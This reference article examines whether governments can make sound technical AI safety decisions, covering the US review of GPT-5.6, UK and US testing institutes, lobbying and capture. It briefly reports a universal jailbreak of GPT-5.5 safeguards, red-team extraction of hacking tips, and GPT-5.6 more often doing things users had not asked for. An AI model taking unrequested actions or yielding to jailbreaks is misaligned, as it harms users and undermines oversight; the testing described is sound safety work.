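# Can governments make good technical decisions about AI safety?

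## What counts as a technical decision about AI safety

A technical decision about AI safety is a choice that depends on how AI systems behave or how people can control them. Governments make such choices when they pick the tests a company must run before releasing a model, or write legal requirements that engineers must meet. Very few governments did this before 2023, when the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and both the UK and the US set up institutes to test advanced models. People often confuse the question of whether governments can make these decisions well with the broader question of whether they care about AI risk.

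### Inside one release decision

In the summer of 2026 the US government in effect decided when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could release a new family of models called GPT-5.6. These were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Because that standard changes as the technology does, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the term a "moving relative benchmark".

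On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. Three weeks later OpenAI held back the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Only government-approved customers would get the model at first (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*), and there were about 20 of them (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*).

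The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which the administration renamed CAISSI that autumn) then tested the model. This was pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before the public can use it. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" during the talks, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

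Clearing a model looks like a single yes or no. It contains at least four judgements, and each needs its own evidence.

One technical decision is judging what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the technical account published with the models, rates all three models in the family High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. In testing, the two stronger models could find software vulnerabilities and pieces of an attack, but they could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves. The High level comes from OpenAI's safety framework, a written policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set limit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, counted twelve companies that had published such a policy. Government testers want to judge capability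 for themselves, and developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking harmful actions, so a test with all of them in place would partly measure what the model refuses to do.

Testers can get a clear measure of a model's hacking skill without learning whether its safeguards hold, as happened with GPT-5.5, the preceding model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its hacking skill and its safeguards separately. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that drew out prohibited material on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

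Harm depends on the world as well as on the model. OpenAI argued that severe harm needs a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. To check this argument, an official has to ask who would try, what tools they already have, and how well the targets defend themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science produced with help from more than 100 experts, defines a release's marginal risk as the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Officials also have to weigh the benefits. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them, in which case every week of delay kept a useful tool from defenders. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that argument, but it may still be right, so somebody in government needs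 to be able to check it.

Another question is what the law can require. The June order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence for new models, so the request to OpenAI formally rested on cooperation. That same month, however, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic, a rival developer, to suspend its most advanced systems. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* pointed out that the order has no rules on when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension and what happens when they run out. It proposed a closed list of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power.

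Answering one of these questions does not settle the next. A highly capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker model with none, and an official with good reason to fear harm may still lack the power to act.

### Will, values and technique

Even if all four judgements came out clearly, people would still have to decide how much danger is too much and want to act.

Governments' will to act on AI safety rises and falls for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, points to the change from the "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 to the Paris "AI Action Summit" of early 2025. In Paris, US vice president JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone's list of possible causes includes changes of government,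 competing priorities and a sharper sense of international competition, none of which is a mistake about how AI works.

Value choices are harder to spot because they often appear in technical documents. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 were meant to "sufficiently minimize" the risks. Tests can estimate how large a risk is, but whether it is small enough depends on how much danger the public should bear and in exchange for what. The choice also involves a tradeoff, since the flagship model's new cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models but also got in the way of some harmless users.

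People disagree about who should make such choices. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contends that the US historically set safety thresholds for dangerous systems through broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts, while AI developers now set their own. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) notes that people also perceive a risk differently depending on whether they chose it and how much control they have over it. A company that chose to build a model and a citizen who did not may therefore disagree about whether the same estimated risk is acceptable, even if both understand the estimate.

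Once politicians have said which harms they want to prevent and what they will give up to prevent them, the remaining decisions are technical. These include which test would detect the danger, whether a safeguard would adequately prevent the harm, and whether a developer can do what a draft law requires.

The line between technical and political decisions is not perfectly clear. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) argues for bringing public deliberation into a tradition that has long treated policymaking as a technical project. This is a fair point, since even the decision to test whether AI models help with biological weapons before testing for something else expresses a priority. The distinction still works if it is used to sort questions rather than people or meetings. A minister and an engineer can work together on both kinds of question, provided they notice when the engineer is setting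 the acceptable level of risk or the minister is voting on a question of fact.

### A yardstick for a good decision

The yardstick used throughout is this reference's own. A good technical decision meets five conditions:

- It aims at the actual cause of the harm.
- It fits the evidence available at the time.
- It asks for something that present methods can deliver.
- It costs no more than the risk warrants.
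- Officials can revise it.

The GPT-5.6 case shows how a measure can meet the first condition for one harm but not for another. Approving customers was a sensible response to the fear that a customer would misuse the model. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things its user had not asked for, though it rarely did. Approving customers does little to prevent this, because it can happen to honest customers too.

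Even a well-intentioned government can easily break the condition about present methods. In mature safety-critical industries, engineers often have to show that a system meets a numerical reliability target. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. A law that demanded such a guarantee would either block every model or, more probably, produce a lot of paperwork without providing the guarantee. Developers can meet a smaller demand, such as a duty to run specified tests and report the results.

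Judging a decision by its cost involves value choices. Under this yardstick, elected politicians set the tolerable level of risk, and the only question about cost is whether a cheaper measure would have reached it. Being able to revise a decision matters because the best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Some steps are also harder to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, once people have downloaded them.

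The condition about evidence means judging a decision by what officials could have known when they made it, not by its outcome. Readers may find this too lenient. If ten governments each approved, without testing, a model with a one-in-ten chance of causing a serious incident, on average nine would see no incident, even though all ten decided equally badly. Frontier releases are few and catastrophes are rarer still, so scoring decisions by outcomes would mostly measure luck and teach officials to copy whoever had been lucky.

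Judging officials by what they could have known is stricter than judging them by what they did know, because it holds them responsible for the results of easy, obvious tests they skipped. In the GPT-5.5 case, it was clear that the institute had not verified the final safeguards, and anyone relying on its findings could have asked for a second look. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) offers a practical way to record such gaps. It asks decision-makers about the safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. They have to name the claims in it that they could drop without changing their minds. They also have to imagine that the decision proves unsafe six months later and describe what they might have misjudged. Written answers would give later reviewers a better basis for judgment than hindsight.

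### Who decides

In the United States, Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so the executive branch works under the June order. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, CAISI tests them, and the courts can review restrictions. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology makes policy and houses AISI, which tests models by agreement with developers. Only Parliament could give either of them a general power to stop a release. In the European Union, the European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's duties on general-purpose models, and the Court of Justice settles what the Act means. In California, the legislature passed Senate Bill 53 in 2025, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The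 attorney general can ask a court to penalise those that do not.

Evidence that a safeguard fails can therefore start an enforcement case in Brussels, while in London it goes back to the developer as advice. Testing alone may also constrain developers less than it seems to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. The institute observes that this requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

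### Telling a failure of skill from a failure of will

In December 2026 most governments are only partly committed to acting on AI risk, so their record is an imperfect test of what a committed government could do. The United States is the clearest case. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described its approach as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". Yet ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that President Trump also asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and that the administration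 has not explained how it will check on them. That request came a few months after the government had been vetting customers.

A government's failure on AI safety came from a lack of technical skill if the officials, with the same aims, budget and legal powers, would have chosen differently after getting excellent technical advice that they understood. Otherwise, the problem was probably a lack of will, or a value choice that the critic dislikes.

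Nobody can run that experiment, but the record usually contains some evidence. Sound advice that reached the decision-maker but was rejected for other reasons suggests a lack of will, while a measure that defeats the government's own stated aim suggests a lack of skill. The most useful evidence is how officials respond once somebody explains the error, because those who wanted the measure to work have a reason to fix it.

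Keeping the framework unpublished was not a technical error, whatever the motive. More expertise would hardly have changed that decision, since anyone can see that outsiders cannot check rules they cannot read. The undefined 30-day clock is more ambiguous. It could be careless drafting, which hurts even a government that wants quick and orderly reviews, or officials may have liked the discretion it gave them. If they leave the clock undefined long after critics have pointed out the problem, the second explanation becomes more likely.

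Funding makes this test harder to apply. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the same Associated Press story. If an agency that small does only limited testing, it looks incompetent to outsiders, but the cause may lie with whoever set its budget. It is fairer to treat the budget as a matter of political will and judge the staff's competence by what they did with the money they had.

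Ignorance of the stakes is the hardest failure to classify as a lack of skill or a lack of interest. Bengio and colleagues distinguish institutions that struggle to build technical capacity from those that may not yet appreciate the scale of what AI could do. The second kind will look unwilling when they are really uninformed. Whittlestone thinks it reasonable to assume that some decision-makers would care more if they had better information, though she adds that the assumption has limits. If good advice would have changed a minister's mind about whether to act, the failure counts as one of skill in the thought experiment.

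## Why a willing government might still choose badly

Some people who take AI risk very seriously expect regulation to make it worse, even if officials sincerely want to prevent a disaster. They think the written rules, agencies and political bargains that officials have to work through can turn a good aim into a harmful measure.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, uses four short stories to argue that regulation could make AI more dangerous. The stories are illustrations rather than forecasts, and some are mutually exclusive. The essay claims that more than one of these patterns will occur if governments pass heavy regulation.

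### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

In one fictional story, a federal regulator refuses to approve an AI company's new model because it is slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with partly shaved heads, facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice, who works on the company's safety team, thinks this hardly matters. She is worried about what else the model may be able to do, which the standard checks do not cover because Congress passed the rules too early. Her manager threatens to fire her if she works on anything except the approval.

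The officials in the story have written a rule about a fault they can see, and complying with it takes up the time of the people most likely to find a fault that nobody has seen. Officials will target the lesser danger if it is much easier to measure, as it often is with AI. Anyone with a set of labelled photographs can measure errors in face recognition, but there is no agreed test for abilities that a model's makers have not thought to look for.

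Alice's time is lost only if companies keep the same number of safety staff after the law passes and the work it requires is of little use for finding real dangers. If the law makes a company hire more people, or obliges it to run the search Alice wanted to run, compliance adds to safety. The essay draws a comparison with institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, but gives no figures for them or for AI. It also leaves out what would have happened without the regulator. Alice and a colleague had already spent three months between them looking for dangerous abilities and found nothing, so the company might well have released the model and given her other work.

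Commercial aviation is very probably safer with regulation than it would be without it, even though aircraft makers spend heavily on paperwork and the rules suit firms that know the regulator well. Pessimists therefore have to do more than point out that rules have drawbacks.

They answer that engineers broadly agree on what makes an aircraft safe, while AI researchers disagree about whether current systems are harmless or on the way to killing everyone. A law passed during that argument may fix in place the opinion of whoever won the political fight. This is a good objection to rules that prescribe a particular safety technique, but a weaker one to rules that make companies report incidents or let outsiders test their models, since people on every side can use the results.

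### Rules that outlive their facts

Everyone in Alice's story knows that the law is out of date, but nobody has begun to change it. An outdated rule does harm if legislators wrote a fact about the technology into it, officials cannot amend it quickly, and companies must follow it instead of something better. Compute thresholds, which are legal cutoffs based on the amount of computation used to train a model, are an obvious candidate for this kind of harm.

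Companies may also work around a rule. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another forum post from 2023, predicts that developers will present a more dangerous model as a small improvement on an old one to avoid costly re-certification. It cites Boeing's 737 MAX as a precedent. This works only if the law lets developers decide what counts as a new model.

Legislators can instead let an agency update the details. But when officials can easily revise a rule, lobbyists can more easily get it changed. Delegating this work helps only if the agency knows enough to tell a good reason for a change from a self-serving one.

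### Licences, bans and who benefits

In another of the essay's stories, a small group wants computing power for a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The regulator keeps refusing but approves requests from defence contractors and large AI companies, whose standard applications fit its forms. One character explains that a coalition with incompatible goals created the agency, so it has procedures but no single purpose. The essay compares this to American environmental law, which in practice has exemptions to speed up oil and gas projects but few similar renewable ones.

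In a worse scenario, a government bans training models above a set amount of computation without a licence. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, disappear, and everyone has to buy from a few large companies, which end up dictating policy to the government. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) similarly argued that strict licensing would concentrate power and could backfire. The scenario can happen only if the limit is low enough to catch ordinary open models, the law doesn't exempt them, and the licence is what keeps smaller firms out. The last condition is doubtful for frontier models, because few organisations can afford to train one anyway.

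The essay also includes a scenario of overreach, in which the US, after a frightening film, shuts down its AI companies and bans linking more than a handful of advanced chips. Researchers move to countries that the US cannot pressure, and within one to four years the danger returns in places less concerned about safety. This exact outcome is not particularly likely, according to the essay. It requires other countries to stay outside any agreement and to have the chips and people to continue the work.

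### Fear of blame

Officials have careers to protect, so they may prefer whichever mistake will bring them less blame. When a drug regulator approves a harmful medicine, the victims can be identified. Patients who died waiting for a good medicine are much harder to identify, so the regulator has a reason to be slow. Officials could have the same incentive after an AI incident, since blocking the next model would look prudent and nobody could point to the people it would have helped.

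Before any incident, officials have an incentive not to act. Krakovna (2020) observed in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* that people who dismiss a risk often pass for prudent sceptics, while those who want early action seem to be panicking. An official who restricts a model causes a visible loss of business but cannot show that the restriction prevented a disaster.

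Fear of blame distorts decisions only when the blame is out of proportion to the harm. An official who would lose her job over an avoidable catastrophe has a good reason to prevent one. The mismatch is probably worst for rare and severe events, which are unlikely to happen during any one official's term. If fear of blame is driving policy, governments will tighten and loosen their rules in response to headlines, even when the evidence has hardly changed.

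### How companies shape what officials know

Regulatory capture shifts a regulator's choices towards the interests of those it regulates. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a strict definition, under which industry influence must cause the policy and the policy must go against the public interest. This excludes good rules that companies persuade officials to adopt and bad rules that officials write without industry influence.

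The researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, before any government in the US, the UK or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. They did not approach anyone who worked for an AI developer at the time, so the results reflect what informed outsiders saw and feared. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and companies' control of information in 9.

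Agenda-setting means influencing which questions officials discuss and how they frame them. Interviewees said that companies published their own safety policies partly to give regulators a starting point, and that companies warned regulation would hand the lead to China. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and is far more able to produce. Technical discussion therefore does not automatically improve policy, but officials benefit from it when they have staff and measurements of their own.

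Companies also hold most of the facts about their models and can choose which to release. Interviewees noted that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and worried that developers could be slow to answer official inquiries. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the resulting problem: "Policymakers, recognizing their own ignorance, seek expertise from those who have it." Those experts often work for the companies that the policy will govern.

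Companies that hire officials gain contacts inside government, and the prospect of a well-paid job may influence officials long before they leave. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, went to Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Cédric O, a former French digital minister with a record of criticising the technology industry, joined the French AI startup Mistral and lobbied for a provision exempting it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Companies can also pay for technical posts in government. The former staffer thought extra expertise made congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme rules. That could reflect capture or better judgement.

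Research funding works more slowly. University researchers often need companies' computers to study large models, which favours projects that the companies find useful. Companies can also fund academics who already agree with them, so they need not change anyone's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that technology firms control the data that scientists would need to assess the firms' products, which is unusual for a scientific problem of this scale. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more and are more inward-looking in what they cite. An official looking for the leading papers is therefore more likely to come across company-funded ones, although high citation counts do not make the research biased.

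Interviewees mostly feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and one economist said that barriers to entry hardly matter next to billion-dollar training runs, which counts against the story about licences. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is more worried about competition. It argues that safety campaigners persuade lawmakers that a technology is dangerous, and established firms then shape the resulting rules to raise their rivals' costs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to pressure from outside the AI industry as well, because lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies all have something to lose from automation.

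Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are far more alarmed. They list 27 mechanisms of capture and find 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, though they say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. Their results also give reasons not to use the counts as a measure. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion. The list also includes hype and companies' complaints of unfair treatment, which may not change any rule. It is more useful as a catalogue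 of methods than as evidence that capture produced any particular rule.

Only some of these methods cause technical mistakes. A minister who weakens a rule to please a donor has given up the rule's aim. But a minister can want a strong rule and still adopt a useless test because everyone who understood the test worked for the developer, a mistake that independent advice would have prevented. Control of information is therefore a greater danger than campaign money to a government that means well.

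### Lobbying and election money in 2026

The companies now spend much more on lobbying than they did when Wei and colleagues held their interviews. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the same quarter of 2026 it reported spending $2.11 million, while OpenAI reported $1.53 million and the chip designer Nvidia $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The three use different accounting methods, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Each figure was a record for the company but not for the industry, since Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

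What AI companies lobby on matters more than how much they spend. They lobby on technical decisions, so they can affect how well officials choose as well as whether they act. OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models and on frameworks for safety oversight, and its contacts included the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relays *Financial Times* reporting, lists rules on the release of new models and on the publication of model weights among the industry's main concerns.

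Election spending mostly affects whether governments are willing to act. It came from two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that donors had given $125 million to Leading the Future and $80 million to Public First.

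AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Their networks spent $21.3 million on a single New York primary, where they fought over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost.

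Campaign spending may still frighten politicians even if it doesn't win many seats. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* (2025), New York's governor was reportedly considering a weaker RAISE Act soon after the first advertisements against Bores ran, though the timing does not prove a connection. The two networks also want opposite things, so it is too simple to say that "the industry" is buying one policy.

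### What governments did with the warnings about COVID-19

In early 2020 governments had money, legal powers and strong reasons to act against COVID-19. Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, used their response to think about "slow takeoff", in which advanced AI arrives gradually enough for people to learn from experience, notice warnings and agree that there is a problem. She argued that the pandemic had offered the same chances and most institutions had wasted them. Lessons from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, did not carry over well because people without symptoms could spread the new disease. Western governments had at least a month's warning, yet most failed to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. As late as March, many people were calling the threat overblown.

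The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* (2025) supports much of this. Its chair, Baroness Hallett, calls February 2020 "a lost month". According to the Inquiry's evidence, a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Scientific advisers gave high-quality advice at great speed, but the government never gave them clearly stated objectives. Its repeated claim to be "following the science" also created the false impression that the scientists were making the decisions.

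Some of the delays seem to reflect a lack of will. In a later note on her post, Krakovna says the UK put off restrictions against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas". Other failures look more like a lack of skill. Governments relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was ready. In the autumn of 2020, England limited gatherings to six people and introduced a system of regional tiers. The Inquiry judged these measures unlikely to work, and ministers passed over a short early lockdown that might have worked. Canada and the UK banned travel to keep out the Omicron variant after it was already spreading at home. A government that does this takes on the political difficulty of acting for little benefit, which is hard to explain by a lack of will unless it mainly wanted to be seen to act.

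Some governments also responded well to COVID-19. In the autumn of 2020, Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that season, and the UK was the first country to begin vaccinating. Krakovna thought governments had generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one.

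AI differs from a pandemic in ways that could make good decisions easier or harder. Infections can double within days, so COVID-19 may be a better guide to a sudden AI emergency than to a gradual one, where officials would have more time. But health officials could count cases and see within weeks whether a policy was working, while nobody has a similar daily measure of how close AI systems are to causing a disaster.

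### Whether skill is the main obstacle

Some advocates of strict rules think that governments lack good AI rules because they are unwilling to pass them, and that it is too early to worry about clumsy laws when there are hardly any.

Weak rules may avoid both problems. A duty to publish safety tests cannot prevent a catastrophe by itself, but it can reveal alarming behaviour, and a testing body with few powers can train the people who will use stronger ones later. But weak rules can also let politicians say that they have already dealt with AI. Psychologists have found mixed evidence on whether agreeing to a small request makes people more willing to agree to a large one, so modest laws may not lead to ambitious ones.

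Skill matters even if willingness is scarcer. An incident could make a government willing to act overnight, but hiring staff and developing reliable tests takes years, so ministers would have to act with whatever expertise they already had.

### Failures to look for

If the pessimists are right, the record of real governments should contain these failures:

- Officials require tests for harms that are easy to measure, while the harms they say they fear most go untested.
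- After a safety law takes effect, developers' safety staff do more paperwork and less work on finding and fixing dangers.
- Officials do little while evidence of a danger builds up, then impose broad restrictions straight after an incident.
- Official tests, limits and definitions closely follow the developers' own, and nobody in government can check them independently.
- Approvals and exemptions go to large, well-connected firms more easily than to smaller ones whose work is no riskier.
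- A rule stays in force after officials have learned that the facts behind it have changed.
- Sound advice arrives in time, but ministers have not told the advisers what they are trying to achieve, or they choose a measure that the advice shows will not work.

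## Hiring and keeping technical staff

Ministers can get plenty of advice from companies, universities, charities and think tanks, often for free. But somebody inside government still has to put questions in a form that specialists can answer, check companies' replies, and notice what those replies leave out.

Noticing an omission is probably the hardest of these jobs. Sayash Kapoor studies how to evaluate AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without a person prompting each step. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, he gave the example of an agent that books flights. Older tests check only whether it booked the right flight. The agent can pass and still have made a huge mistake along the way, which shows only if someone looks at every step it took. A company could honestly report that its agent nearly always books the right flight, and an official who had never read an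 agent's logs would have no reason to ask for more.

Technical staff also answer questions that nobody could have written into a contract beforehand. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that about 80% of his advisory work there was at first on safety cases, but by the end about 80% was on a broad mix of research and policy, with a focus on catastrophic risk. Some of his favourite meetings brought together specialists in machine learning, law, policy and the civil service to work out how the government should deal with AI.

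People with technical expertise in AI are rare in government. The director of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, calls expertise and staffing inside key institutions "uncomfortably scarce" in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). GovAI trains people for these jobs, so it has an interest in making that claim, but the record of the three best-known bodies mostly supports it.

### How the UK staffed its institute

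AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up the department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the institute among the functions that moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Its senior staff have included Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who led OpenAI's governance team. In August 2025 Leung also became the prime minister's AI adviser, splitting her time between the two jobs (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Ministers could therefore put technical questions to someone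 who worked with the institute's testers every week.

Ordinary civil service pay would hardly attract the researchers the AI Security Institute wants, so it supplements their base pay with an allowance. *Misuse Red Team*, its job advert from September 2026, seeks researchers to attack models' safeguards and find weaknesses. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and the top salary consists of £74,605 in base pay and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The post is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists, on the grounds that it needs deep expertise in frontier AI.

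Pay was only one of the obstacles. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), advertised a loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months as "not fair and open", the civil service's label for a job that skips the usual open competition. AISI can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while its policy staff must meet the normal nationality rules. Technical candidates take coding tests and research interviews.

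Even with these exemptions, the institute cannot match the companies' pay. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that many of the institute's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what some called a "tour of duty" in government. The 2024 and 2026 adverts both offered £105,000 to £135,000 for levels 5 and 6, because the allowance shrank to match the rise in base pay. The institute relies on recruits who value the work and the early access to models enough to accept far less money, and some will stop doing so when they have children or a mortgage.

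The results so far are good. The same newspaper reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The institute's red team, which simulates attacks, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Without such a team, the government would have had to rely on the company's account of how well the safeguards worked.

Salaries high enough to attract good staff do not guarantee that AISI can test new models, because it cannot force developers to provide them and a foreign government can block access. According to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express, reports in September 2026 claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI wrote that month that no organisation outside the US had access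 to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By October it was testing the latest generation of models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### CAISI after April 2026

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does a similar job to AISI on $10 million a year. Employing a hundred people at £85,000, a mid-level AISI salary, would cost about £10 million with pension contributions, or roughly $13 million. CAISI therefore could not pay AISI's technical staff even if it spent nothing on computers or offices. The gap will probably widen. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that AISI would get an additional £120 million. Even spread over four years, that would be several times CAISI's annual budget.

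CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. The administration acted after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to *Washington Post* reporting cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with the company, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

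Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over as CAISI director and resigned in July after three months. An official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). This makes his exit less alarming, but it also means that CAISI had no permanent director after Burns. The head of NIST has been acting director since Fall left.

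Officials also restricted what the centre could publish. In May the White House made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. CAISI carried on testing models internally. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and publication had still not resumed when the Associated Press wrote about the centre in November.

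OpenAI was among those who defended CAISI, calling for it to have more resources and responsibilities. The companies' support is weak evidence about CAISI's competence in either direction. Praise from the companies it inspects should worry a regulator, since they may find it lenient. But CAISI can only advise, and the alternative was testing by security officials whom the companies knew less well and who might have delayed their releases.

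The halt will probably weaken technical skill over time, because scientists have less reason to join if they cannot publish. AISI's job adverts list the chance to publish as a benefit. Neither the halt nor the decision to keep the testing framework unpublished came from a lack of skill.

### Two readings of the move to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House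 office.

Critics see a loss of independence and fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, or make political decisions about matters such as bioweapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks the administration treats model safety as a national security matter to justify secrecy and executive discretion.

Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps funding. Obscurity has not protected CAISI, which lost a director and its right to publish while it was formally a technical unit inside a standards agency. Test results also have little value if nobody with authority reads them.

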